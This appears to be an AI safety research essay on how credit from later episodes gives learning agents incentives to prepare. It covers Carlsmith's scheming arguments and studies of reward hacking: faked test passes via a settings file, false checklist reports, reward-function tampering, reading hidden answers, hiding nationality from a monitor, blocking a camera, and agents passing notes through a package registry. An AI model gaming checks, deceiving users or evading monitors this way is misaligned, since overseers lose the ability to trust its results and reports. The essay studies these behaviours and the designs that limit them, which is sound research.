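Ordinary gradient descent passed the first test, and REINFORCE passed the second. In both tests, Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. After every $T$ steps, it ranked the learners by their performance at the last step, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. Neither the reward nor the loss changed, yet learners with this outer loop often failed both tests.

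The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1000 learners. Failure occurred only with a large enough population and short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate a lot, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

One explanation is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale than the learners. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE loop that maximized the summed reward of the last $T$ steps, which is a cumulative objective over $T$ one-step episodes. Agents passed when $T$ was 1 and failed when it was greater, as the credit formula predicts.

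Population-based training (PBT) led to cooperation even at $T=1$, where its horizon is no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues explain this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another learner. At the next step the new defector earns 1/2, while the original one earns −1/2 because it defected on the previous step. PBT replaces the original defector with a copy of the new one, so the number of defectors stays the same. One step later both defectors earn −1/2 and the cooperators have the highest reward, so PBT starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators. If the same rule continues, all five learners cooperate and earn 0 again by the seventh step. Selection favours learners in a good situation, which are mostly those that have been cooperating.

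Q-learning can fail for a related reason without any outer loop. It keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues again set the discount to zero and made the agent choose at random on one step in ten. If the previous action were equally likely to be either, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection mostly follows defection and earns −1/2. The two estimates can therefore end up almost equal. Whenever the estimate for defecting rises above the estimate for cooperating, the agent defects for a while, earns −1/2 on most of those steps, and the estimate falls back.

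This happened in 10 of 30 runs. In those runs the agent cooperated most of the time and both estimates stayed near −0.07. It still cooperated when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. In the other 20 runs it always defected. Krueger and colleagues started every run, though, by giving the agent an invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and beginning as if the agent had just cooperated. Without that start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little idea of how often Q-learning would fail in practice. An agent that could see its previous action and kept separate estimates for after cooperating and after defecting would find defecting better by 1/2 in both cases.

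### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, in which $N$ learners work in $N$ copies of the environment and the program moves each learner to another copy at every step. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Since population-based training compares learners with one another, helping a competitor lowers a learner's own rank.

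Swapping reduced failures to near the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exceptions were small populations with short intervals, such as 10 learners with $T=1$, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Once Krueger and colleagues introduced swapping with Q-learning, no agent cooperated most of the time.

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted how likely a user was to click on each type of article, and the service drew the top article at random according to those probabilities. Showing an article to one type of user raised that type's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. These changes occurred with any recommender, so they tested whether an outer loop made them larger. They ran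 the simulation 20 times with ordinary training and 20 times with population-based training, using 20 learners and intervals of 10 steps.

Accuracy rose faster under population-based training than under ordinary training. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. At any given accuracy above 60%, users had changed more under population-based training, so better predictions alone do not explain the extra change. Below 60%, they had changed less. This pattern held only if the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

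Context swapping did not help here. With ordinary training it mainly slowed learning, and with population-based training it made no clear difference to how fast or how far the users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment, because users in different copies of the environment develop different interests and a learner that moves between copies needs different predictions in each. The same limitation would affect an agent with a tool folder, since swapping works when the copies stay similar and the tools an agent builds make its copy differ from the others.

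### Persistence and credit

Training rewards preparation only if something lasts between episodes and later reward reaches the update. Either condition can hold without the other, which gives four cases:

| | Later reward does not reach the update | Later reward reaches the update |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes leave nothing behind | Standard training: no incentive to prepare is present | No incentive is present, and the later reward only adds noise |
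| Episodes leave something behind | Agent with a shared tool folder and per-episode reward: an incentive is present but hidden | RL² and LaMer: an incentive is present and revealed |

The RL² networks of Duan and colleagues carry information from one episode to the next in their hidden state, and LaMer, the method of Jiang and colleagues, carries it in the text in its context.

The agent with a tool folder may still build up a good library, as Skill1 does, but it gets no credit for giving up reward on one task to make the next one easier. The version of MAGE that credited each episode only with its own reward belongs in the same category, since its reflections stayed in the context.

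Designers can reveal the hidden incentive by raising $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ above zero, or by adding an outer loop that keeps whichever agents do best after many tasks, without changing the tasks, the tools or the reward. A team might do either simply to improve performance. Krueger and colleagues warn that if developers don't know their learning algorithm is hiding an incentive, a harmless-looking change like this can greatly alter the system's behaviour.

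The table describes incentives in training. Safety researchers worry mostly about the trained model, and getting from one to the other takes an argument with four steps:

1. Credit that stops at the end of an episode gives an agent no incentive to invest in later episodes.
2. Credit from later episodes gives it such an incentive within a trial.
3. Incentives in training shape what the trained model is disposed to do.
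4. The disposition carries over past the end of the trial.

If all four hold, a model trained on short trials would tend to give up present reward for later gains over periods its training never covered.

### Whether per-episode credit leaves an incentive to invest

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives earns far more in the long run than one that always takes, so one might expect training to produce giving.

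Carlsmith thinks plain policy gradient methods train the agent to take, as in Krueger and colleagues' test. After a day of giving, giving earns 10 points and taking earns 11. After a day of taking, giving earns 0 and taking earns 1. Taking earns one more point either way, and the update doesn't credit a choice with the situation in which the agent made it.

In a footnote he says that he is still a little unsure. An agent that doesn't know what happened the day before would earn much more than it expected on a good day, so training might reinforce whatever it did then, including giving. For the simplest case, the average update answers this. Let $p$ be the probability of giving, set by a single weight $\theta$ as in the robot example, and let $g$ be the share of days that follow a day of giving. Then

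$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]=\alpha\,p(1-p)\,\big[10g-(10g+1)\big]=-\alpha\,p(1-p)$$

The 10 points cancel because the agent makes a new random draw for today's choice, and good days are equally common for both choices. The points make single updates larger and noisier, but giving still becomes rarer on average.

The cancellation fails if something links the choice to the situation. It can fail in Q-learning because the agent repeats its actions while its estimates mix rewards from different situations, and it fails in population-based training because that method compares learners with different histories. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the final game. This favours agents that sacrificed earlier games to do well in the last. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the most successful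 one also select in this way, though Carlsmith expects such selection to be much weaker than gradient descent.

The reward within an episode can also be based on a forecast of later outcomes. In *non myopia stories*, a programmer scores each new software feature by guessing how many users it will attract. An agent that learns to estimate future users will score well, even though each episode ends when the programmer gives the score. But the score depends on the programmer's forecast and doesn't change if the users never arrive. A feature that secretly inflated next month's user count would earn nothing extra unless the programmer foresaw the inflation and approved of it.

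The first step of the argument therefore holds for policy gradient training with no outer loop, as long as the claim covers only investments that don't already earn their reward in the present episode.

### What credit from later episodes adds

Under the credit formula, an investment that loses $c$ now and gains $b$ in the next episode gets more credit than its alternative when $wb>c$. However, agents trained this way often don't invest. RL² avoided exploration in Norman and Clune's treasure rooms, and LaMer's trials end at the first success, which leaves little time to benefit from an investment.

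These cases show that agents may not pursue the incentive, or that it is small, but either can change. Norman and Clune's results depended on whether the agent could already use what it found, so a more capable model could pursue an incentive that a weaker one missed. Wang and colleagues' network did pursue the incentive, learning to pull a low-reward arm because its reward revealed where the best arm was.

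An agent can prepare for later episodes only through what persists between them. In LaMer, every attempt starts from the same state and only the text in the context carries over, so the agent can do little to prepare beyond finding things out and writing useful reflections. If it also had files, a user account or a way to influence the person who scores its work, the same credit rule would also apply to changes it made to those. Whether the resulting behaviour is welcome therefore depends as much on what persists as on the objective.

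### From incentives to dispositions

Policy gradient training makes past actions more likely when they came with more reward, but the trained model doesn't necessarily seek reward. A commenter on *non myopia stories* gives the example of a stamp-collecting AI whose outer loop copies the best collectors. The commenter thinks this would produce a system that repeats behaviours that led to stamps in the past, without necessarily working out which action will bring the most stamps. Another commenter replies that a system able to plan would outperform one that relies on repetition, because it can adjust to a change before losing reward, so the outer loop would come to favour planners.

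The third step doesn't depend on whether a robot maps every new building out of habit or because it predicts the benefit, since either robot is disposed to prepare. The difference matters outside training. The habitual robot would map whenever a situation looked familiar, even on a last day when mapping is useless, while the planning robot would prepare wherever it expected a gain, including in ways that never came up in training.

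A more serious complication is that dispositions don't come from reward alone. A language model can imitate the many people with long-term aims in its pretraining text. *non myopia stories* suggests that training may also favour long-term goals because they are simpler. For example, "collect stamps until midnight" has to specify an end date, which "collect stamps" does not. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about a model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem, which may learn to care whether the problem gets solved without the time limit becoming part of its goal. So a model can come to care about later episodes even under strict per-episode credit.

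Per-episode training pushes against a goal that extends beyond the episode whenever acting on that goal loses reward. In Carlsmith's example, a model that spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century earns nothing, so training makes the letter less likely. He adds that such a goal can survive if it rarely leads the model to give up reward. A model that wants gold coins for all time behaves in training just like one that wants them only for this episode, unless it has a chance to give up coins now for coins later.

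Credit from later episodes therefore adds an incentive for long-term aims within a trial and removes the pressure against them. If a robot starts with some inclination to map buildings, per-episode credit would remove that inclination, while cumulative credit would strengthen it.

### What happens at the end of the trial

Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit seems natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training updates respond to an action's consequences. Designers often choose the intuitive episode to match the incentivized one, but they can misjudge the match. In Carlsmith's example, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time, and each prediction might seem like a separate episode. But training also rewards early computation that helps with later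 predictions, because of how the network passes information forward, so the incentivized episode is longer than one prediction.

For RL², the intuitive episode is one run through a maze, and the incentivized episode is the trial. A trial is equivalent to one long episode, so a cross-episode objective moves myopia from the episode boundary to the trial boundary. Training gives an RL² agent no incentive to sacrifice reward in one trial to earn more in the next. LaMer's training likewise gives no credit for reward earned after the third attempt.

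The farther away the new boundary is, the less protection it gives. Three attempts at a Sokoban puzzle leave little room for harmful plans, but a trial made up of a year of office work would leave a lot, because the boundary would not discourage plans that succeed within the year. Carlsmith notes that a model whose only goal is reward in the incentivized episode may still deceive people or try to escape control to get it, especially if the episode is long. He also thinks that goals reaching beyond the incentivized episode are more likely in models trained on long-term tasks.

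The fourth and least certain step is whether the agent's disposition to prepare stops at the trial boundary. Training discourages some late preparation. If the robot maps the building on the last day of a trial, it earns 4 instead of 6 and gets no later benefit, so an agent that can tell which day is last will learn not to do it. But this only teaches the agent not to prepare when nothing follows. Training programs normally clear the persistent state between trials, so the agent never has a chance to prepare for the next trial and never loses reward by trying. The training data is equally consistent with "prepare while this trial lasts" and "prepare whenever state persists".

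The agent may not know clearly where the trial ends, either. Carlsmith notes that a model may track time in units that suit its own situation, such as steps or text produced, and that these may not match the span the designers intended. The prompts that Yang and colleagues print for MAGE include the model's earlier reflections but not the number of attempts remaining. A model could learn to count the reflections and treat the third attempt as the last. It could also learn to act as if another attempt always followed, which would lose some reward only in the third attempt.

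MAGE provides some evidence about how a model behaves beyond the number of episodes it was trained on. Yang and colleagues trained it on three episodes and tested it for up to ten. Its Webshop score reached 100% by the fifth episode, so it evidently still worked after the third.

Yang and colleagues count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in the first $k$ episodes, so this score can't fall as $k$ grows and is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems. Even if the agent learned nothing between episodes, five independent attempts at MAGE's first-episode rate of 66.4% would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time. On Sokoban, three independent attempts at the first-episode rate of 40.6% would reach 79%, slightly more than MAGE's final 77.3%. In practice, attempts are not independent, since a task the agent fails once is probably hard for it, so some of the rise probably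 does reflect learning. Jiang and colleagues' per-episode baseline mostly repeated its failures, so extra attempts alone can bring very little.

Continued adaptation is different from investment. In the fifth Webshop episode, the agent tries to buy the right product using what it already knows, which loses no reward. To show that a disposition to invest extends beyond the training horizon, a model trained on three episodes would have to give up reward in the third for a gain that arrives only in the fourth or later. Training would have discouraged that trade, because it would have counted only the loss. MAGE's tests contain no such choice.

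A researcher could add one by offering the model a tool in the third episode that takes half its steps to build and helps only from the fourth episode on. Accepting would be good evidence that the disposition had carried over. Refusing would be harder to interpret because, as Carlsmith notes, a model that understands it is in training might turn down a trade it wants if accepting could lead training to change its goals.

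## Unwanted preparation and ways to limit it

Under the cumulative objective, the robot earned more credit for tampering with its counter than for mapping the building. An agent that writes code has many more ways to change how its later work is scored.

### Two files with the same credit

Suppose a coding agent works through three tasks in the same folder, and its files stay there from one task to the next. It earns 1 for a task if the automatic tests pass and 0 if they fail. Without preparation, it has a 60% chance on each task. During the first task it can also write one of two files:

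- A test helper, which runs the relevant tests after every edit and shows which line failed. It raises the agent's chance on each later task to 90%.
- A settings file that makes the test program report success even when a test has failed. The program reads its settings when a task begins, so the file has no effect until the second task. It works on three tasks in four. On the rest the agent has its usual 60% chance, so later tests also pass 90% of the time.

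Writing either file takes time and lowers the chance on the first task to 50%.

| Choice in task 1 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Cumulative credit | Credit at $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0.6$ | Later tasks really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write neither file | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.18 | 60% |
| Write the test helper | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.36 | 90% |
| Write the settings file | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.36 | 60% |

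The credit formula has no term for the last column. If the agent is equally likely to write either file at the start, training makes both more common by the same amount on average.

On harder tasks, the settings file earns more credit than the helper instead of tying with it. Suppose the agent has only a 20% chance of passing without help, the helper raises it to 30%, and writing either file still lowers the chance on the first task by 10 percentage points. The settings file still works on three tasks in four, so later tests pass 80% of the time. The cumulative credit is then 0.7 for the helper and 1.7 for the settings file.

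An agent can also prepare by finding out how the scorer works. It might deliberately submit an incomplete solution to the first task to learn which gaps the tests miss. In the Bayes-adaptive formula, the scorer's rules are part of the unknown environment, so information about them is valuable, just as information about a floor plan is. If several agents share a memory, one of them could leave a note claiming that the team has agreed to ignore a certain failing test. Writing the note earns credit if a later agent or reviewer believes it and the score goes up.

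Per-episode credit discourages both files, since writing either one earns 0.5 on the first task and writing neither earns 0.6. It would not discourage a settings file that took effect immediately. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models trained on coding tasks where they could raise their reward by solving the problem or by rewriting the tests that scored them. Most of the early rewrites failed because the models wrote tests that their own solutions could not pass. The models then went back to solving the tasks, made too little progress, and returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. This pattern held across five training runs for both models.

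### Reward hacking over repeated attempts

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested whether four OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview) would discover it by themselves if given several attempts at a task. After each attempt, the program showed the model its reward and, if this was too low, asked it to reflect on how to do better. Earlier attempts and reflections stayed in the context, and the trial ended at the first success. This structure is close to that of a LaMer trial, but without any training.

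They adapted five tasks from earlier work, in rough order of seriousness:

1. Agree with the user's opinion on a question of philosophy.
2. Give a generous rating to the user's bad poetry.
3. Tell the user that a safety checklist is complete when it is not, although a comment in the file warns that the user will check.
4. Make the same false claim without the warning in the file.
5. Change the function that computes the model's own reward.

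For the checklist without the warning, GPT-4o-mini never made the false claim in 10,240 single attempts, GPT-4o made it in 0.2% of 1,024, and o1-mini in 1.1% of 256. With reflection, GPT-4o-mini made the claim in 2% of trials, and the rates for the other three models rose to as much as 97%. The reflection rates count trials in which the model made the claim at least once, so extra attempts alone would raise them somewhat. But at o1-mini's rate of 1.1%, only about 10% of trials with ten independent attempts would include the claim, so reflection must explain most of a rate near 97%. Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to change the reward function.

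A truthful report about the checklist scored −1, so the models could earn a high reward only by reward hacking. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would cheat if it could also succeed honestly.

McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on the first four tasks in turn, fine-tuning it on its successful attempts at each task before moving to the next. One version of the training allowed a single attempt, while the other allowed up to five with reflection. Both had the same limit on generated text. With single attempts, two of three runs stopped early because the model produced too few successes to train on, and no run led to reward tampering. With reflection, the model changed its reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely. Only one single-attempt run finished all four tasks, so the comparison of reward tampering is based on very few runs.

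The program trained the model only on the successful attempt, so the earlier failed attempts and reflections received no cross-episode credit. In one example, the model first reports truthfully that the checklist is incomplete, then writes a reflection in which it plans to deceive the user, and then lies. LaMer's objective would also credit the reflection. Such training seems likely to make deceptive plans more common, but this experiment didn't test that.

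Newer models behave similarly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put a simulated file system around a set of text games and hid the solution in one of the files, so that a program could detect cheating with certainty. They had each model play ten games of Wordle in a row, with full memory of earlier games, and repeated this 20 times. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes read the solution, often only after several games. Once a model had done it, it almost always did it again, perhaps partly because it remembered where the file was and no longer had to search for it. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this test.

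In separate tests with single games, Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as the game got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating made it less common but did not eliminate it. The arithmetic of the two files suggests that an agent under training would also cheat more as the game got harder.

Several other results support this. In *COBALT* (2026), models revised their code over several turns using test feedback. When some of the tests were wrong, even recent models often fitted their code to the faulty feedback, and training on deliberately faulty examples only partly corrected this. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), language models behaved safely without a memory, but some acted unsafely when their memory held records of past successes and failures. Such behavior does not always require repeated attempts. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that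 frontier models in simple grid worlds earned a high visible reward while doing badly on a hidden safety objective, without any training on the task.

These studies show that models can find unwanted ways to earn reward when something persists between attempts. None measures how much more often a model would use them after training that credits actions with reward from later episodes.

### MONA: credit from the next action and an overseer

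*MONA*, by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, comes closest to testing the effect of the credit rule. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The credit for an action is

$$C_t=r_t+A_t$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a model or a fixed rule, and gives the estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

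MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the hack requires at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues built three environments where this was possible and used them to compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two language-model environments, both kinds of training used the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the first step with reward from the second.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, every test used a list that was already in order, and the model's solution returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate, thorough tests. The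 MONA-trained model earned less measured reward but did better on those tests. Each method had ten runs. The prompt told the model to start out as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it learned.

The second environment was a simulated loan office. The model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Under ordinary training the model scored higher because it had learned to describe the finances more negatively for one nationality, which the monitor reading the summaries did not catch. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's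 performance fell sharply. The MONA-trained model stayed at about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a four-by-four grid where an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box fall in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. The researchers varied the horizon, the number of steps over which training counted reward. With a horizon of one step, the agent scored once, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When the overseer's estimates were noisy, the agent needed a horizon longer than one step to do the task well, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

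All the steps in these environments lie within one episode, so a per-episode objective would have fully credited the trivial tests and the coded summaries. The results are still relevant to trials, because a trial is equivalent to one long episode. If each of the two language-model steps is treated as a one-step episode, ordinary training uses the same weights as the cumulative objective, and the test file or summary is the persistent state. MONA then uses the weights of the per-episode objective, with approval added. It remains untested whether ordinary training and MONA differ in the same way when each episode has many steps and the agent can leave tools and files behind.

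In the follow-up *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the neural network results that Farquhar and colleagues had released. The agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and in 0% after MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with one that a program learned from examples. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely does the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once.

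### Four designs compared

Designers can limit preparation by changing who judges it, which policy gets credit for it, how far ahead training counts reward, or what carries over from one episode to the next.

| Design | Preparation that training still rewards | What it blocks | Main cost | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at the time of the action, with no later credit | Whatever the overseer expects to be useful | Preparation whose only merit is a higher later score | Overseer's effort, and the loss of useful preparation that looks pointless | Experiments within one episode, reasoning for trials |
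| Separate policies, with later credit only for exploring | Anything the exploring policy does that helps later | Incentive for the working policy to give up present reward | Whole episodes spent on exploring | Experiments on learning to explore, reasoning for reward hacking |
| Short trials or a low $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ | Preparation that loses little and helps soon | Expensive or slow preparation | Useful tools that take long to pay off | One grid-world experiment within an episode, arithmetic for trials |
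| Limits on what persists | Anything that works through the remaining channels | Changes to whatever the program resets | Useful notes and tools lost in the reset | Experiments without training, reasoning for training |

In the two-file example, writing either file earns a credit of 0.5 plus the overseer's approval, while writing neither earns 0.6. Training favours the helper if its approval is above 0.1. The helper's real benefit over the two later tasks is 0.6, so training would still favour it if the overseer underestimated that benefit almost sixfold. Training disfavours the settings file as long as its approval stays below 0.1.

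That depends on what the overseer estimates. An overseer who forecasts the later test score should approve the settings file as much as the helper. Farquhar and colleagues describe an overseer in the loan environment who consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. The researchers also tested approval based on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model finished the task, and its score served as the approval for the first step. The model soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary.

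The experiments suggest that adding approval while keeping credit from later episodes would fail, since the ordinarily trained models had the same step-by-step feedback as the MONA models and still learned to cheat. In the two-file example, writing the settings file earns 0.5 more cumulative credit than writing neither file, so the overseer would have to notice it and penalize it by more than that. Later outcomes can also affect training more slowly, through the overseer. If a team regularly retrains the overseer model on which tools raised later scores, that retraining works like an outer loop with a long horizon, and the overseer may come to approve settings files. This last point is based on reasoning, not experiments.

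**Separate policies.** First-Explore and DREAM train one policy to explore and another to exploit. If only the exploring policy gets credit from later episodes, the exploiting policy has no incentive to neglect its current task to build something for later. The exploring policy still has that incentive. In First-Explore, its own reward has no effect on its training, so it would write either of the two files, and it would probe the scorer if that helped the next exploiting episode. DREAM rewards its exploring policy for information about the environment, so that policy has no direct reason to write a settings file. It would still learn to probe the scorer if scorers differed between training environments and knowing the difference helped the exploiting policy.

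The main advantage of separate policies is that designers can restrict only the exploring one. They could let it read files but not change them, or run it in a copy of the folder that they delete afterwards. But the separation may be incomplete. First-Explore's two policies share all but the last layer of a network, so training one may affect the other. The experiments by Norman and Clune and by Liu and colleagues tested how well agents explore, and neither gave the agent a scorer to tamper with.

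Lowering the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ doesn't selectively discourage harmful files, because its effect depends only on how much reward writing each file loses now and gains later. With three tasks, training favours the test helper when $0.3(\gamma_{\text{traj}}+\gamma_{\text{traj}}^2)>0.1$, which means a discount factor above about 0.26. The same threshold applies to the settings file if it takes as long to write. But a settings file may be a single line, and if writing it lowers the chance of success on the first task by 2 points instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 0.06. Between 0.06 and 0.26, training would favour the settings file and not the helper. A discount factor low enough to discourage both would also remove nearly all useful preparation.

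A short trial has the same weakness. With one later task and no discount, the helper is still worthwhile, and so is the settings file, which takes less effort. A fixed horizon does guarantee that reward beyond it has no direct effect, whereas a discount only shrinks that effect. In Camera Dropbox, a shorter horizon reduced cheating, but Farquhar and colleagues also construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks two steps ahead earns less than one that looks one step ahead. They caution that an agent with a short horizon can still stumble on a longer hack if its early steps happen to earn reward. The relevant experiment for cross-episode credit is missing. Jiang and colleagues varied LaMer's discount factor, but they measured task success, not reward hacking.

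**Limits on persistence.** A designer can restore the tests and their settings from a clean copy before every task and leave the agent's own tools in place. Writing the settings file then earns 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, a total of 1.7, less than the 1.8 for writing neither file. Writing the helper still earns 2.3. Of the four designs, this one separates the two files most clearly, and the designer doesn't have to judge any particular file. It works because the designer knew in advance which files affect the score. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues tried, is related because it sends the effects of an action to a different learner.

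Restoring files doesn't stop an agent from learning how the scorer works and writing that down. Restricting its memory to short notes doesn't prevent this either, since the models in the checklist experiment went from an honest report to a false one using only text. However, LaMer's good results with reflections alone suggest that limiting memory may reduce performance only slightly in some tasks.

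Agents may also find channels that the designer overlooked. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used prompts to give one agent an unwanted goal. A later, normal agent carried out that goal in 71% of runs with no defence and 34% when another model checked the memory. Without a memory tool, it still did so in 11% of runs, because agents used ordinary files instead. Since the prompts supplied the goals, these figures measure how well the limits work, not whether training would produce such goals. Das and colleagues also describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in separate runs of an OpenAI security evaluation used an internal package registry as a message board, with later agents reading and building on earlier notes. Resetting each agent's own files would not have closed that channel.

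### Preparation that the overseer doesn't recognize

The main objection to approval is that it can reward only preparation that the overseer recognizes as useful. Suppose the coding agent reorganizes a project in a way that looks pointless but would speed up the next twenty tasks. The overseer does not approve, the agent loses reward on the current task, and training makes the behaviour rarer. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert observers first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because its value surprised humans.

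One reply is that the overseer only has to judge a plan, which is usually easier than inventing it or carrying it out. An agent trained with MONA can therefore do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Let $\pi$ be an expert's policy, and let the approval for an action be the reward the expert would expect to earn from the resulting state onwards, written $V_\pi$. The agent then chooses

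$$\arg\max_a\big(r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(s')]\big)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is the best action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. An agent that chooses this way in every state earns at least as much as the expert. This follows from a standard result in reinforcement learning, the policy improvement theorem. If the approval instead reflects the value of the best possible policy, the agent's policy is optimal. The proofs assume perfect training and an overseer who estimates these values correctly, which real overseers can't do for long tasks. They show that approval doesn't limit an agent to imitation, but they don't show that an overseer would approve the reorganized project.

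Before the overseer judges an action, the agent can also explain why it is a good idea, or the overseer can ask a research team. Either would probably lead the overseer to approve some unfamiliar but useful tools it would otherwise reject. However, an agent can earn approval within a single step by giving a persuasive but false explanation. A more capable forecaster brings back the prediction-market problem.

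The other part of the reply is that some rewards are more reliable than others. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a winning move is good even if no one understands it. A coding agent's test score is less reliable. When an action nobody understands raises the score, it may be a clever reorganization or a settings file that doesn't improve the work, and crediting later scores would reinforce both. MONA gives up some useful actions to avoid the misleading ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often a high score is misleading and how much harm follows, and none of the experiments measures either for deployed agents.

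In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They considered those systems too weak, and the stakes of their uses too low, to justify the lost performance, and recommended better monitoring first. Incidents like the one in July 2026 weaken the argument about low stakes but don't change the argument about performance. There is some mixed evidence on how imperfect approval affects performance. In Camera Dropbox, an agent with noisy approval could still do the task well if its horizon was longer than one step, while in Heath's small pilot with learned approval, the agent rarely did the task as intended.
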